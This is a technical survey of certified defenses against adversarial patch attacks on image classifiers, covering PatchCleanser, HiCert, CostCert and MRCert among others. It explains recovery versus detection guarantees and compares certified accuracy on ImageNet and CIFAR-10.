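PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet classes ranges from 4% for screens and Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed, to 100% for hamsters and African hunting dogs. Object size and hidden symbols don't fully explain these differences. ImageNet contains several similar Swiss breeds, so hiding a few distinctive features may be enough to change the predicted label. The network probably also confuses some of these dogs without any mask.

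Voting works poorly for objects that are hard to recognize from a fragment. Brendel and Bethge give examples from BagNet, which often treats typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer. In one photograph of a thimble, small pieces look like parts of a gas mask. A classifier that sees nearly the whole object can use the object's overall shape to avoid such mistakes.

Small objects are a problem for column voting too, because most columns miss them. With Salman and colleagues' settings, an object w pixels wide appears in at most w + 18 columns. Certification requires at least 102 votes for the winning class, so the columns that show an object less than 84 pixels wide can't provide enough. The remaining votes have to come from columns that show only background, where water, for example, might lead the classifier to vote for "ship".

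Masks can cause a different problem if black squares mean something in the task, for example if the classifier has to recognize masks. Xiang and colleagues suggest using coloured masks in such cases and training the classifier to tell them apart from real ones.

Some lost certificates are unavoidable. Xiang and colleagues show ImageNet photographs in which a 32×32 square can cover the whole object. If an attacker places the patch there, no defense can recover the label from the object itself.

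## Which defenses return the right label, and which only raise an alarm?

Even when a defense cannot recover the right label, it may still be able to warn that something is wrong. Certified detection accepts such a warning in place of the correct label. Let D be the defended classifier, which may now return either a label or an alarm, and let x be a clean image with true label y. The two guarantees are

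recovery: D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x)

detection: D(x′) = y or D(x′) = alarm, for every x′ in A(x)

A recovery certificate therefore implies a detection certificate, but not vice versa. Both definitions start from a clean image with a known label, so neither applies directly to an input that may already contain a patch.

Interval bounds, derandomized smoothing, Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard, BagCert and PatchCleanser always return a label and certify recovery. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, ScaleCert and PatchCensor certify only detection. These four hide one region at a time, either in the image or inside the network, and raise an alarm if the resulting labels conflict.

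### Why one mask is enough for an alarm

The simplest detector of this kind can use the same covering mask set as PatchCleanser. It labels the whole image and then each masked copy. If all the labels agree, it returns that label, and otherwise it raises an alarm. A clean image has a certificate if the base classifier F labels it correctly under every single mask:

F(x ⊙ m) = y for all m in M

Suppose an attacker adds a patch and the mask m* hides it. The masked copy is then the same as it would be without the patch, so its label is y. If the unmasked patched image gets a wrong label, that label differs from the masked copy's label, and the detector raises an alarm.

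PatchCleanser needs pairs of masks because it must choose among conflicting labels, while a detector can stop once it finds a conflict. With 36 masks, a detection certificate depends on 36 labels and a recovery certificate on 666. The 666 include each mask paired with itself, so any image that PatchCleanser certifies also passes the one-mask detection test with the same network and masks.

The converse fails when two masks together hide something important. In the earlier dog example, the classifier returned "dog" under mask A or mask C alone but "cat" under both. That one error could make PatchCleanser return "cat" for a patched image. A one-mask detector would raise an alarm, because the classifier returns "cat" for the whole image but "dog" when mask C hides the patch.

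### Four detectors

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certified detector. To detect a 5×5 patch, it slides a 7×7 grey square over the image one pixel at a time and classifies every masked copy. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it completely hides the patch at a 3×3 cluster of neighbouring positions.

Each cluster votes for a class if the average confidence in that class, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise, it abstains. If different clusters vote for different classes, the defense raises an alarm. The defense certifies an image if every cluster votes for the true class, because the attacker cannot change the vote of the cluster that hides the patch.

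A higher threshold makes more clusters abstain, which prevents false alarms but reduces the number of images that can be certified. On CIFAR-10, the setting with the fewest false alarms had 92.4% clean accuracy and certified 43.8% of images. The setting with the most certificates had 78.8% clean accuracy and certified 77.6%.

Sliding the square one pixel at a time is impractical for large photographs. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *ScaleCert*, calculated that a 224×224 image would need about 36,481 masked copies against a 2% patch, which would take 49 seconds on a data-center GPU.

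PatchGuard++ avoids most of this work by masking BagNet's grid of features instead of the image, so the network extracts the features only once. It raises an alarm if masking any window of features changes the label and the new label has confidence above τ. To certify an image, it must predict the correct label with confidence above τ whichever window is masked. On CIFAR-10, PatchGuard++ reached 76.3% certified accuracy, close to the best Minority Reports result of 77.6%, with about a hundredth of the computation. On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 28.0% to 39.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 62.9% to 60.9%.

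ScaleCert reduces the number of masks by keeping only the strongest activations in an early layer, typically the top 10% to 20%, and setting the rest to zero. Regions of the image that don't feed into the remaining activations cannot affect the label, so the defense doesn't have to mask them. An ImageNet photograph then needs fewer than 100 masks.

Han and colleagues chose this design after finding that patches concentrate strong early activations in one place. In about 75% of patched images, the strongest activations formed a single cluster, while over 75% of clean images had more than three. ScaleCert certified 55.4% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, with 58.5% clean accuracy. Han and colleagues give a proof of the guarantee, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, do not consider it deterministic.

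*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) uses a vision transformer and hides a region by preventing the other blocks from attending to it. The method was applied to a pretrained network without further training. The paper reports 81.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 67.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. Zhou and colleagues cite 69.4% from a corrected version of the paper.

### Why detection and recovery figures need separate lists

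An image counts towards a detector's certified accuracy if every successful attack on it triggers an alarm, but towards a recovery defense's only if the label stays correct under attack. McCoyd and colleagues nevertheless compared their detector's 43.8% on CIFAR-10 directly with the 30.3% that interval bounds certify for recovery. Han and colleagues separate the two kinds of defense in their results table.

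Papers also define clean accuracy differently. McCoyd and colleagues count a clean image as correct only if it gets the right label and raises no alarm. Huang and colleagues count only the label, so the 81.8% clean accuracy they report for PatchCensor is the accuracy of the transformer without a defense.

Counting false alarms as errors makes a large difference for one-mask detectors. If such a detector labels the whole clean image correctly, it raises no alarm exactly when every masked copy also gets that label. The certificate requires the same condition, so the share of clean images labeled correctly without an alarm equals certified accuracy. For PatchCensor, that share would be under 70%.

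In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues compared Minority Reports and PatchCleanser on ImageNet with the same vision transformer, the same masks and a 2% patch. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images for recovery. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% for detection, but only with a lower clean accuracy. When its clean accuracy was about 84%, similar to PatchCleanser's, both certified roughly 60%.

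When predictions on masked copies of an image differ, a detector can either raise an alarm or ignore the disagreement, but ignoring it weakens the guarantee. PatchCleanser avoids this trade-off on many clean images because it uses a second round of masks to resolve harmless disagreements.

### When is an alarm good enough?

An attacker may not need a wrong label to do damage. The definition of detection allows an alarm on every patched image, so a sticker that only triggers alarms can stop the system from giving any answer. Triggering an alarm is also easier than causing a silent error. With a one-mask detector, the attacker only has to change the label of one masked copy to trigger an alarm, while a silent error requires the same wrong label on the whole image and every masked copy.

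Xiang and colleagues raise this objection in the PatchCleanser paper with the example of a fully autonomous car that has no human driver to take over. Endless alarms could disrupt such a car as much as wrong labels would.

The case for detection is strongest where someone can act on the warning. Huang and colleagues argue that a driver-assistance system should tell the driver when it cannot handle a situation instead of making an unreliable prediction. They also note that the threat model covers accidental damage, such as a blurred spot on the camera lens.

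Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint that uses face recognition. If results without an alarm are reliable, the guards can spend less time on people who don't trigger one. A criminal with an adversarial sticker on his face may trigger an alarm, but he can't pass as someone else without triggering it. Forcing alarms gains him little here, since each alarm leads to closer inspection.

### ViP and CrossCert

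ViP, a 2022 defense by Li, Zhang and Xie, supports both recovery and detection. Its base classifier is a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that learns to reconstruct the hidden parts of images before it learns to classify. This training suits it to masked inputs.

In detection mode, ViP requires predictions to agree under single masks. It certified 74.6% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, the highest figure among the earlier detectors that Zhou and colleagues list. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same rule to their own masked autoencoder, using PatchCleanser's masks, they certified 69.3%. Some of ViP's lead over PatchCensor may therefore come from differences in training or masking.

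CrossCert (2024) runs two recovery defenses of different types and compares their labels. If both have a certificate for an image, both return the true label whatever the patch contains, so there is no alarm. If only one has a certificate, that one still returns the true label, so a wrong label from the other triggers an alarm.

In the first case, where both defenses certify the image, an allowed patch also can't trigger an alarm, so the objection about endless alarms doesn't apply. But CrossCert has to run two defenses, and its certified detection accuracy on ImageNet is 64.8%, lower than that of PatchCensor or ViP.

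### HiCert and the price of more certificates

One-mask agreement fails when the classifier mislabels the image under even one mask. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads correctly when unmasked but reads as 100 under some masks. An attacker can place a patch where one of those masks would hide it. If the patch makes the classifier read 100 on the whole image and under all the other masks, all the labels agree and the defense raises no alarm.

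HiCert, the defense that Zhou and colleagues propose, also takes the classifier's confidence into account. It raises an alarm if

- any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or
- any masked copy gets the same label with confidence below a threshold τ.

A clean image has a certificate if every wrong label among its masked copies has confidence below τ. To see why this works, take any patched image with a wrong label and a mask m* that hides the patch. The attacker cannot change the label or the confidence under m*. There are three possibilities:

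1. The label under m* is correct. It conflicts with the wrong label of the whole image, so there is an alarm.
2. The label under m* is wrong and differs from the label of the whole image. This also causes an alarm.
3. The label under m* is the same wrong label. Its confidence is below τ, so the second rule raises an alarm.

HiCert can certify some images where a mask hides the whole object, if the classifier's guess has low confidence. The proof doesn't require the classifier to label the whole clean image correctly, so HiCert can also certify misclassified images.

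Detection rules that certify more images also raise more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules on ImageNet, using the same masked autoencoder, 36 masks and a 2% patch for each. The network's accuracy without alarms was 82.5%. The second column below is derived from their breakdown of the results.

| Detection rule | Clean images with the right label and no alarm | Certified accuracy | False alarms among correctly labelled images | Misclassified images without an alarm |
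|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 0.7% | 98.3% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 13.7% | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

PatchGuard++ ignores conflicting labels with low confidence, while HiCert treats low confidence as a reason for an alarm. At the same threshold, each defense therefore certifies the correctly labelled images that the other lets through without an alarm, so their two percentages are swapped.

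With τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every image that the network labels correctly, but it raises an alarm on nearly half of them when no patch is present. With τ = 1, it would certify every image and always raise an alarm, so a detector's certified accuracy means little without its false alarm rate.

Some of the extra alarms are useful because they catch ordinary classification errors. Among images that cause no alarm, 91.3% have the right label with one-mask agreement and 97.5% with HiCert at τ = 0.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several photographs in quick succession to deal with noisy alarms, since similar images of the same class often get different results.

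Certified accuracy also does not count HiCert's certificates for misclassified images. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier mistakes for a no-limit sign. The clean image may trigger an alarm, but an attacker could add a patch that suppresses the alarm and keeps the wrong label.

PatchCensor and ViP don't protect against this, because they guarantee an alarm only if the patch changes the label that the clean image would get. One-mask agreement offers little protection either, since only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images had the correct label under every mask. HiCert certified about two thirds of the misclassified images at τ = 0.8.

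Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors. With a 32×32 patch, they could fool one-mask agreement without raising an alarm on almost every uncertified ImageNet image they attacked. On German traffic signs, they succeeded on more than a quarter of such images. A missing certificate is therefore much stronger evidence of a real weakness on ImageNet than on the traffic signs.

Even at τ = 0.9, HiCert cannot certify every image. Many of the uncertified images contain objects from two classes, so masking one object makes the classifier predict the other's class with high confidence. In the rest, the mask makes a single object look like something else.

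### Keeping the true label on a shortlist

A top-k certificate relaxes recovery: it guarantees only that the true label stays among the k highest-ranked labels. This can be enough when a person chooses from a list, as in a shopping app that suggests products from a photograph.

PatchGuard can give such certificates, but it compares the true class with each rival separately, each time assuming that the attacker can use the whole patch to help that rival. To push the true label down several places, however, an attacker has to divide the corrupted votes among several rivals.

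CostCert, the defense in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, takes into account that a changed vote can go to only one other label. In the paper's example, panda has 9 votes, cat 4 and dog 4. A patch can change 3 of the panda votes, which leaves panda with 6. Those 3 votes could raise either cat or dog to 7, but not both. Comparing panda with each label separately allows both to overtake it, and so guarantees only that panda stays in the top three.

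The two classes cannot both overtake panda, so it stays in the top two. Each would need two extra votes just to tie with it, or four in total, and the attacker has only three.

For each patch position, CostCert performs the following check:

1. Count the votes outside the patch's reach.
2. Count how many rivals already have at least as many of these votes as the true class. If there are k or more, the check fails.
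3. Otherwise, choose enough of the next closest rivals to bring the number to k.
4. Add up the votes these extra rivals need to draw level with the true class.

If, at every patch position, this total is greater than the number of votes the patch can control, the true label must stay in the top k. The method only has to sort the rivals by their votes instead of trying every way of dividing the corrupted votes.

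The advantage grows with patch size. CostCert evaluates PatchGuard with a standard vision transformer as the base classifier. Against a 32×32 patch, the median ImageNet image had a top-1 certificate. Against an 80×80 patch, the smallest k that PatchGuard could certify for the median image was 1,000, which is no guarantee because ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. Against a 96×96 patch, which covers about 18% of the image, CostCert's certified accuracy was as high as 57.3%, while PatchGuard's was zero.

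PatchCleanser's proof requires the base classifier to rank the true label first under every pair of masks. If the true label comes second under even one pair, the image gets no top-k certificate for any k.

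## Can a certificate be trusted when the image may already carry a patch?

Researchers measure certified accuracy on clean, labelled test images, but a deployed system receives images that have no labels and may already carry a patch.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish two uses of a certificate. After training, a developer can run the certification check on a labelled test set to measure certified accuracy. After deployment, the system can run the check on each incoming image, return the predicted label if the check succeeds and abstain if it fails. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the second use standard.

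In *CrossCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that recovery defenses don't tell users which labels are safe. The defense labels a patched image correctly if the original image was certified but may mislabel it otherwise, and the user can't tell which case applies.

### Why a vote margin works in both directions

Voting defenses can provide the missing sign. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They made it for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, but it applies equally to a single label for the whole image.

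Let x̂ be the image that the system receives and x the clean image behind it, which the system never sees.

1. The two images differ only inside one square, so x̂ is in A(x).
2. Restoring the original pixels is also a change inside that square, so x is in A(x̂).
3. A certificate for x̂ proves that the defense D gives every image in A(x̂) the same label.
4. Therefore D(x) = D(x̂).

The certified label is the one that the defense would have returned without the patch.

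The second step requires a threat model in which the attacker can reverse the change. An attacker who can only darken pixels, for example, could not restore the original image. For such cases, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* defines an inverse set, which contains every image the attacker could have turned into the received one. For patches, the inverse set is A(x̂).

The vote-margin theorem of Levine and Feizi holds for any image, clean or patched, so their certificate needs no adjustment. Suppose a system receives an image 224 pixels wide and classifies 224 columns, each 19 pixels wide. Dog gets 180 votes and cat gets 30. A 32-pixel patch can affect at most 50 columns, so on the clean image dog would have had at least 130 votes and cat at most 80, and the system would also have predicted dog.

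Certified detection can't guarantee the label of an image that may already carry a patch. Yatsura and colleagues explain that the guarantee depends on checking both the clean image and the patched one, and the system has only one of them. If the clean image would have failed the check, a patched version may pass it with a wrong label, as with the 50 km/h sign that a patch caused to be classified as 100 km/h.

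### When the patched image keeps its certificate

An attacker who can't change the label may still remove the certificate. Suppose the image with 180 votes for dog and 30 for cat is clean. It has a certificate because its lead of 150 is more than the required 100. A patch could change the count to 130 for dog and 80 for cat. The label would still be dog, but a lead of 50 is too small to certify the patched image.

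Mangal and colleagues note that a failed certification check guarantees nothing, and that an attacker can exploit such failures to reduce the usefulness of a system that abstains without a certificate.

Round-trip certified accuracy is the share of clean images that are correctly classified and certified, and whose patched versions would all be certified too. Yatsura and colleagues propose certifying the clean image against two independent patches to establish this without checking every patched version. The first patch represents the attack, and the second represents the further change that a certificate on the attacked image must allow for.

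In a voting defense, a patch that reaches Δ votes can reduce the lead by 2Δ. To be certified, the patched image must still have a lead of more than 2Δ, so the clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ. These figures are for 224 columns, each 19 pixels wide.

| Patch | Votes it can reach | Lead for an ordinary certificate | Lead for a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 34 | more than 68 | more than 136 |
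| 32×32 | 50 | more than 100 | more than 200 |

The winner needs 163 of the 224 votes for an ordinary certificate against the larger patch and 213 for a round trip, if all the remaining votes go to one rival.

Yatsura and colleagues tested the idea only on a toy example, a patch covering 0.1% of the image. Their defense masks the image in several ways, fills in the hidden parts, and certifies a pixel if it has the same class in every resulting segmentation. With column masks, one patch can affect two of the segmentations, so the defense needs at least five masks for an ordinary certificate and nine for a round trip. With nine masks, about a ninth of the image is visible in each masked copy, compared with a fifth when there are five. The stricter check certified the correct class for 42.0% of pixels on one dataset and 28.2% on another.

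### Why double masking cannot certify a successful patch

In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues adapt PatchCleanser's two-mask test to unlabelled images by replacing the true label with the base classifier's label for the whole received image:

F(x̂ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = F(x̂) for all m₁ and m₂ in M

They then prove that if a clean image x passes this test, every patched version x′ that changes the base classifier's label, so that F(x′) ≠ F(x), fails it.

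1. Some mask m* hides the whole patch, so x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*.
2. Because x passes the test, F(x ⊙ m*) = F(x).
3. Therefore F(x′ ⊙ m*) = F(x), which differs from F(x′).
4. The test on x′ requires F(x′ ⊙ m*) = F(x′), so x′ fails.

PatchCleanser still returns the right label for x′ but can't prove that it is right, because the masked copy that makes recovery possible also breaks the agreement that the certificate requires.

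Leaving the whole image out of the comparison would help only against weak patches. The copy under m* keeps the old label, so the test would still fail if the patch changed the label of any other masked copy. Requiring agreement under more masks wouldn't help, because m* would still restore the old label.

CrossCert partly solves this problem. In its version of PatchCleanser, the second round tests every first-round mask instead of only those that gave a minority label. A patched version of a certified image then always gets its label before the final step, where the defense falls back on the majority label. CrossCert can therefore attach a warning to any label from that step. But a label without a warning may still be wrong, because a patched version of an uncertified image can also get its label at an earlier step.

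### MRCert's four cases

MRCert uses different tests for clean and patched images. It checks the following cases in order and returns a label from the first that applies.

| Case | Condition | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any two masks leave the label of the whole image unchanged | F(x̂) |
| 2 | Some mask m₁ gives a label that any two further masks leave unchanged | F(x̂ ⊙ m₁) |
| 3 | Two different masks m₁ and m₂ give a label that any two further masks leave unchanged | F(x̂ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) |
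| 4 | None of the above | F(x̂) |

The label gets a certificate if either of these stricter conditions holds:

- Any three masks leave the label of the whole image unchanged.
- Some mask m₁ gives a label that any three further masks leave unchanged.

The first condition is meant for clean images and the second for patched ones. Labels from cases 3 and 4 never get a certificate.

In one example, a photograph of a dog carries a patch that only mask C hides, and the classifier labels the whole image "cat". Case 1 does not apply because mask C changes the label to "dog". Case 2 applies if the label stays "dog" when any two masks are added to C, and the label gets a certificate if it also stays "dog" when any third mask is added. As in PatchCleanser, a mask that leaves the patch visible and gives a wrong label fails the test, because adding C changes the label back to "dog".

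To see why the second condition is enough, let y be the label under m₁. Let z be any image that differs from x̂ by one patch, and let m₂ hide the area where they differ. Under m₁ and m₂, z looks the same as x̂, so the masked z is labeled y even after two more masks. Each of the first three cases tests the label it returns with m₁ and m₂ among the masks, so they can only return y for z. Case 4 can't arise, because m₁ and m₂ satisfy case 3 or, if they are the same mask, case 2. The clean image is one possible z, so its label is also y.

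The order of the cases affects accuracy. Case 1 comes first so that clean images rarely reach the recovery steps. If case 3 came before case 2, a clean image would have to keep its label under four masks instead of three to get an ordinary certificate.

Case 2 tests two further masks because z may contain two patches, the attacker's and one more. If m₁ hides neither, a single further mask may hide only one of them, and the other could keep the label wrong.

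For a round trip, the clean image must keep its label under any four masks. One of them can hide the attacker's patch, and the other three then satisfy the second condition for a certificate. This requirement is strict because PatchCleanser's standard set of 36 masks produces 66,711 different masked copies with up to four masks, compared with 666 with up to two, and four masks can hide almost a third of the image.

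### How often MRCert certifies

Zhou and colleagues compared the round-trip certified accuracies of MRCert and column voting, using the check from Yatsura and colleagues. Both defenses used vision transformers on 224×224-pixel images.

| Dataset | Patch | Voting | MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16×16 | 30.5% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet | 32×32 | 12.1% | 15.6% |
| ImageNette | 16×16 | 80.5% | 87.4% |
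| ImageNette | 32×32 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16×16 | 56.9% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 28.6% | 28.2% |

MRCert leads in every row except the last, where the two are nearly equal. Double masking has no round-trip figure because that would require proving that no patch can change the base classifier's label for the whole image, which its two-mask test can't do.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random images from each dataset. For each image, they optimized patches from 80 random starting points, with 150 steps each, and kept the most harmful result. The table covers the images that the base classifier mislabelled after the attack, and shows how many of them each defense still labelled correctly and certified. The double-masking baseline is PatchCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, which uses the same base classifier as MRCert.

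| Dataset | Patch | Base classifier's accuracy under attack | Certified by MRCert | Certified by double masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16×16 | 14.6% | 35.1% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 32×32 | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |
| ImageNette | 16×16 | 54.6% | 88.1% | 0% |
| ImageNette | 32×32 | 0% | 80.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16×16 | 67.2% | 41.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 0.8% | 46.6% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, MRCert certified a larger share of the mislabelled images against the larger patch. This is likely because the small patch fooled the classifier on only a third of the images, which were probably the hardest to certify. The classifier got some of the mislabelled images wrong even before the attack, so the certified share is probably higher among images whose label the patch changed.

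MRCert gave both the right label and a certificate to 44.2% of all 500 attacked ImageNet images with the 16-pixel patch, and to 24.8% with the 32-pixel patch. Both figures are higher than the round-trip accuracies, which are lower bounds for any patch. The attack targeted only the base classifier, not the recovery step, so an attack designed to remove MRCert's certificates might lower the figures toward those bounds.

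### What the stricter test costs

MRCert gives up some certified accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, it certifies 57.8% of them against a 16-pixel patch and 39.5% against a 32-pixel patch, while double masking certifies 63.5% and 53.4%. MRCert also recovered fewer correct labels in the attack experiment. With the 32-pixel patch, it classified 49.0% of the attacked ImageNet images correctly and double masking classified 62.2% correctly, although none of double masking's correct labels had a certificate.

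If a system acts only on certified labels, an attack could leave it without a usable label for many images. Against a 32-pixel patch, MRCert guarantees a correct and certified label for only 15.6% of ImageNet photographs.

The guarantee also assumes that the received image differs from a clean image by at most one allowed patch. If the patch is larger than the defender planned for, a wrong label may get a certificate.

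Even within the threat model, a certificate proves only that the patch didn't change the label. If a defense labels a clean photograph of a dog "wolf", it may give the patched photograph the same wrong label with a valid certificate. Zhou and colleagues see this as a particular weakness of voting, because its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 71.4%, compared with 81.3% for MRCert. A certified label can be wrong only if the clean image's label is also wrong, so voting could certify a wrong label for at most 28.6% of the test images, and MRCert for at most 18.7%.

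## What do the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results since 2020 show?

In 2020, derandomized smoothing certified 14.0% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. PatchGuard raised the best figure to 26.0%, and PatchCleanser raised it to 62.1% in 2021. Better training of PatchCleanser's base classifier brought it to 64.9% in 2023. CertMask reported 75.5% in November 2025 but gave no proof that it recovers the right label. On CIFAR-10, with a 5×5 patch, the best figure rose from 30.8% with interval bounds in 2020 to 92.0% in 2023, and CertMask reports 96.4%.

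### ImageNet

Many of the comparison figures in later papers come from a table in the PatchCleanser paper, where Xiang and colleagues compare their defense with earlier ones. The first five rows below are from that table and show the state of research in 2022.

The other rows cover newer methods. ECViT and ViP, both from 2022, use column voting with vision transformers, as Salman and colleagues' smoothed vision transformers do. PatchCURE can restrict self-attention in some layers to small groups of blocks and then apply double masking to the resulting features. Greedy Cutout, by Saha and colleagues, trains PatchCleanser's base classifier on images covered by the masks that most increase its loss.

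Xiang's *patch defense leaderboard* ranks results for this patch size and lists recovery and detection separately. The figures for ECViT, the larger ViP network and the best Greedy Cutout result come from there. Its newest entry dates from October 2023, and according to a note in the companion *adv patch paper list* (2021), that list's maintainer stopped tracking new papers around January 2024. The last three rows therefore come from the papers themselves.

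| Defense | Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | BagNet-17 | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 2020 | ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| BagCert | 2021 | similar to BagNet-17 | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 2021 | ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |
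| ECViT | 2022 | ViT-B | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| ViP | 2022 | ViT-B | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| ViP, larger network | 2022 | ViT-L | 74.1% | 45.4% |
| PatchCURE, fast setting | 2023 | ViT-B with local attention | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| PatchCURE, most robust setting | 2023 | ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 2023 | ViT-B | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Column voting from CrossCert | 2024 | vision transformer | 71.4% | 41.2% |
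| CertMask | 2025 | ViT-B | 84.5% | 75.5% (recovery not proved) |
| MRCert | 2026 | vision transformer | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The widest gap is between PatchCleanser and the four defenses above it. PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of the images, and each of those four defenses classifies fewer than that correctly even without a patch. An image counts as certified only if it is classified correctly, so the four defenses could not have closed the gap with better proofs alone.

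Transformers also improve column voting, but with ViT-B it still certifies only 38% to 42% of images, about 20 percentage points fewer than PatchCleanser. The larger ViT-L adds only a few points. Voting defenses with transformers certify 53% to 61% of the images they label correctly, while PatchCleanser certifies 74%.

PatchCURE's two rows show the two ends of its range of settings. The fast setting certifies more images than any of the voting defenses, and the most robust setting is about level with PatchCleanser. MRCert's figure is low because its task is harder. Its certificates have to work without the true label and require agreement under three masks instead of two.

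The first five defenses rank in the same order for patches covering 1% and 3% of the image, but PatchCleanser loses less accuracy as the patch grows. Between those sizes, PatchGuard's certified accuracy falls from 32.3% to 19.7%, while PatchCleanser's falls from 66.4% to 59.0%, or from 65.6% to 62.3% with Greedy Cutout training. Saha and colleagues sized Greedy Cutout's training masks for a 3% patch, which may be why it helps most at that size. The version trained this way certified 63.1% against a 2% patch. The 64.9% in the table is for a version that assumes a known patch size of 2%.

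### CIFAR-10

The first six rows below again come from the PatchCleanser paper. PatchCURE, CrossCert and MRCert are tested on images enlarged to 224×224 with a 32×32 patch, instead of the usual 5×5 patch on the original images. The 32×32 patch covers 2.0% of the image and is about 4.6 pixels wide at the original resolution, so their task is slightly easier.

| Defense | Year | Network | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
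|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2020 | five-layer convolutional | 2.4% | 47.8% | 30.8% |
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | BagNet | 2.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 2020 | ResNet-18 | 2.4% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard, ablated images | 2020 | ResNet-18 | 2.4% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
| BagCert | 2021 | similar to BagNet | 2.4% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ViT-B | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
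| Smoothed vision transformer | 2021 | ViT-B | 2.4% | 90.8% | 67.6% |
| PatchCURE | 2023 | ViT-B with local attention | 2.0% | 96.8% | 70.3% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout | 2023 | ViT-B | 2.4% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| Column voting from CrossCert | 2024 | vision transformer | 2.0% | 89.3% | 68.6% |
| CertMask | 2025 | ViT-B | 2.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% (recovery not proved) |
| MRCert | 2026 | vision transformer | 2.0% | 97.6% | 67.4% |

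On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser leads the best earlier defense by 29.1 points, compared with 36.1 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 now leaves less room for improvement. With Greedy Cutout, certified accuracy is only 6.8 points below clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 17.5 points on ImageNet.

PatchGuard leads BagCert by 3.3 points on ImageNet but trails it by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. The two PatchGuard results come from different versions of the defense, because each table shows the version that did better on that dataset.

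Clipped BagNet and derandomized smoothing have almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Clipped BagNet certifies 9.3% of images and derandomized smoothing certifies 56.2%. Against a smaller 2×2 patch, Clipped BagNet certifies 44.2%. Its clipped votes usually favour the right class, but by too small a margin to withstand the larger patch.

The network trained with interval bounds, by contrast, has low clean accuracy. It labels fewer than half of all images correctly, though the bounds certify 64% of those, a share close to that of derandomized smoothing. Its clean accuracy depends heavily on the patch size because it trains on the bounds for that size. For a 2×2 patch, it reaches 65.8% clean accuracy and 51.9% certified accuracy.

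### Is CertMask's figure a record for recovery?

Lyu and colleagues place CertMask's masks so that exactly k of them hide any allowed patch, with k = 6 in their main results. The base classifier labels each masked copy of the image once. If all the labels agree, the defense returns that label. Otherwise, it returns a label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none.

An attacker can defeat this rule even if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask. Suppose a photograph of a dog carries a patch that makes the classifier label it "cat". The six masks that hide the patch restore the label "dog". A seventh mask that covers most of the patch may also restore it. "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six, so the defense returns the majority label, "cat".

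For certified detection, it is enough that the model labels the image correctly under each mask applied alone, as in the one-mask detectors. CertMask's results are close to the one-mask detection figures that Xiang lists for the same three kinds of network. All the figures below are for ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image.

| Network | PatchCleanser, recovery | One-mask detection | CertMask |
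|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 53.0% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Vision transformer | 62.1% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| ResMLP | 53.8% | 67.5% | 69.8% |

CertMask's masks measure 48×48 pixels and PatchCleanser's 64×64, which could explain why CertMask scores one or two points higher than one-mask detection.

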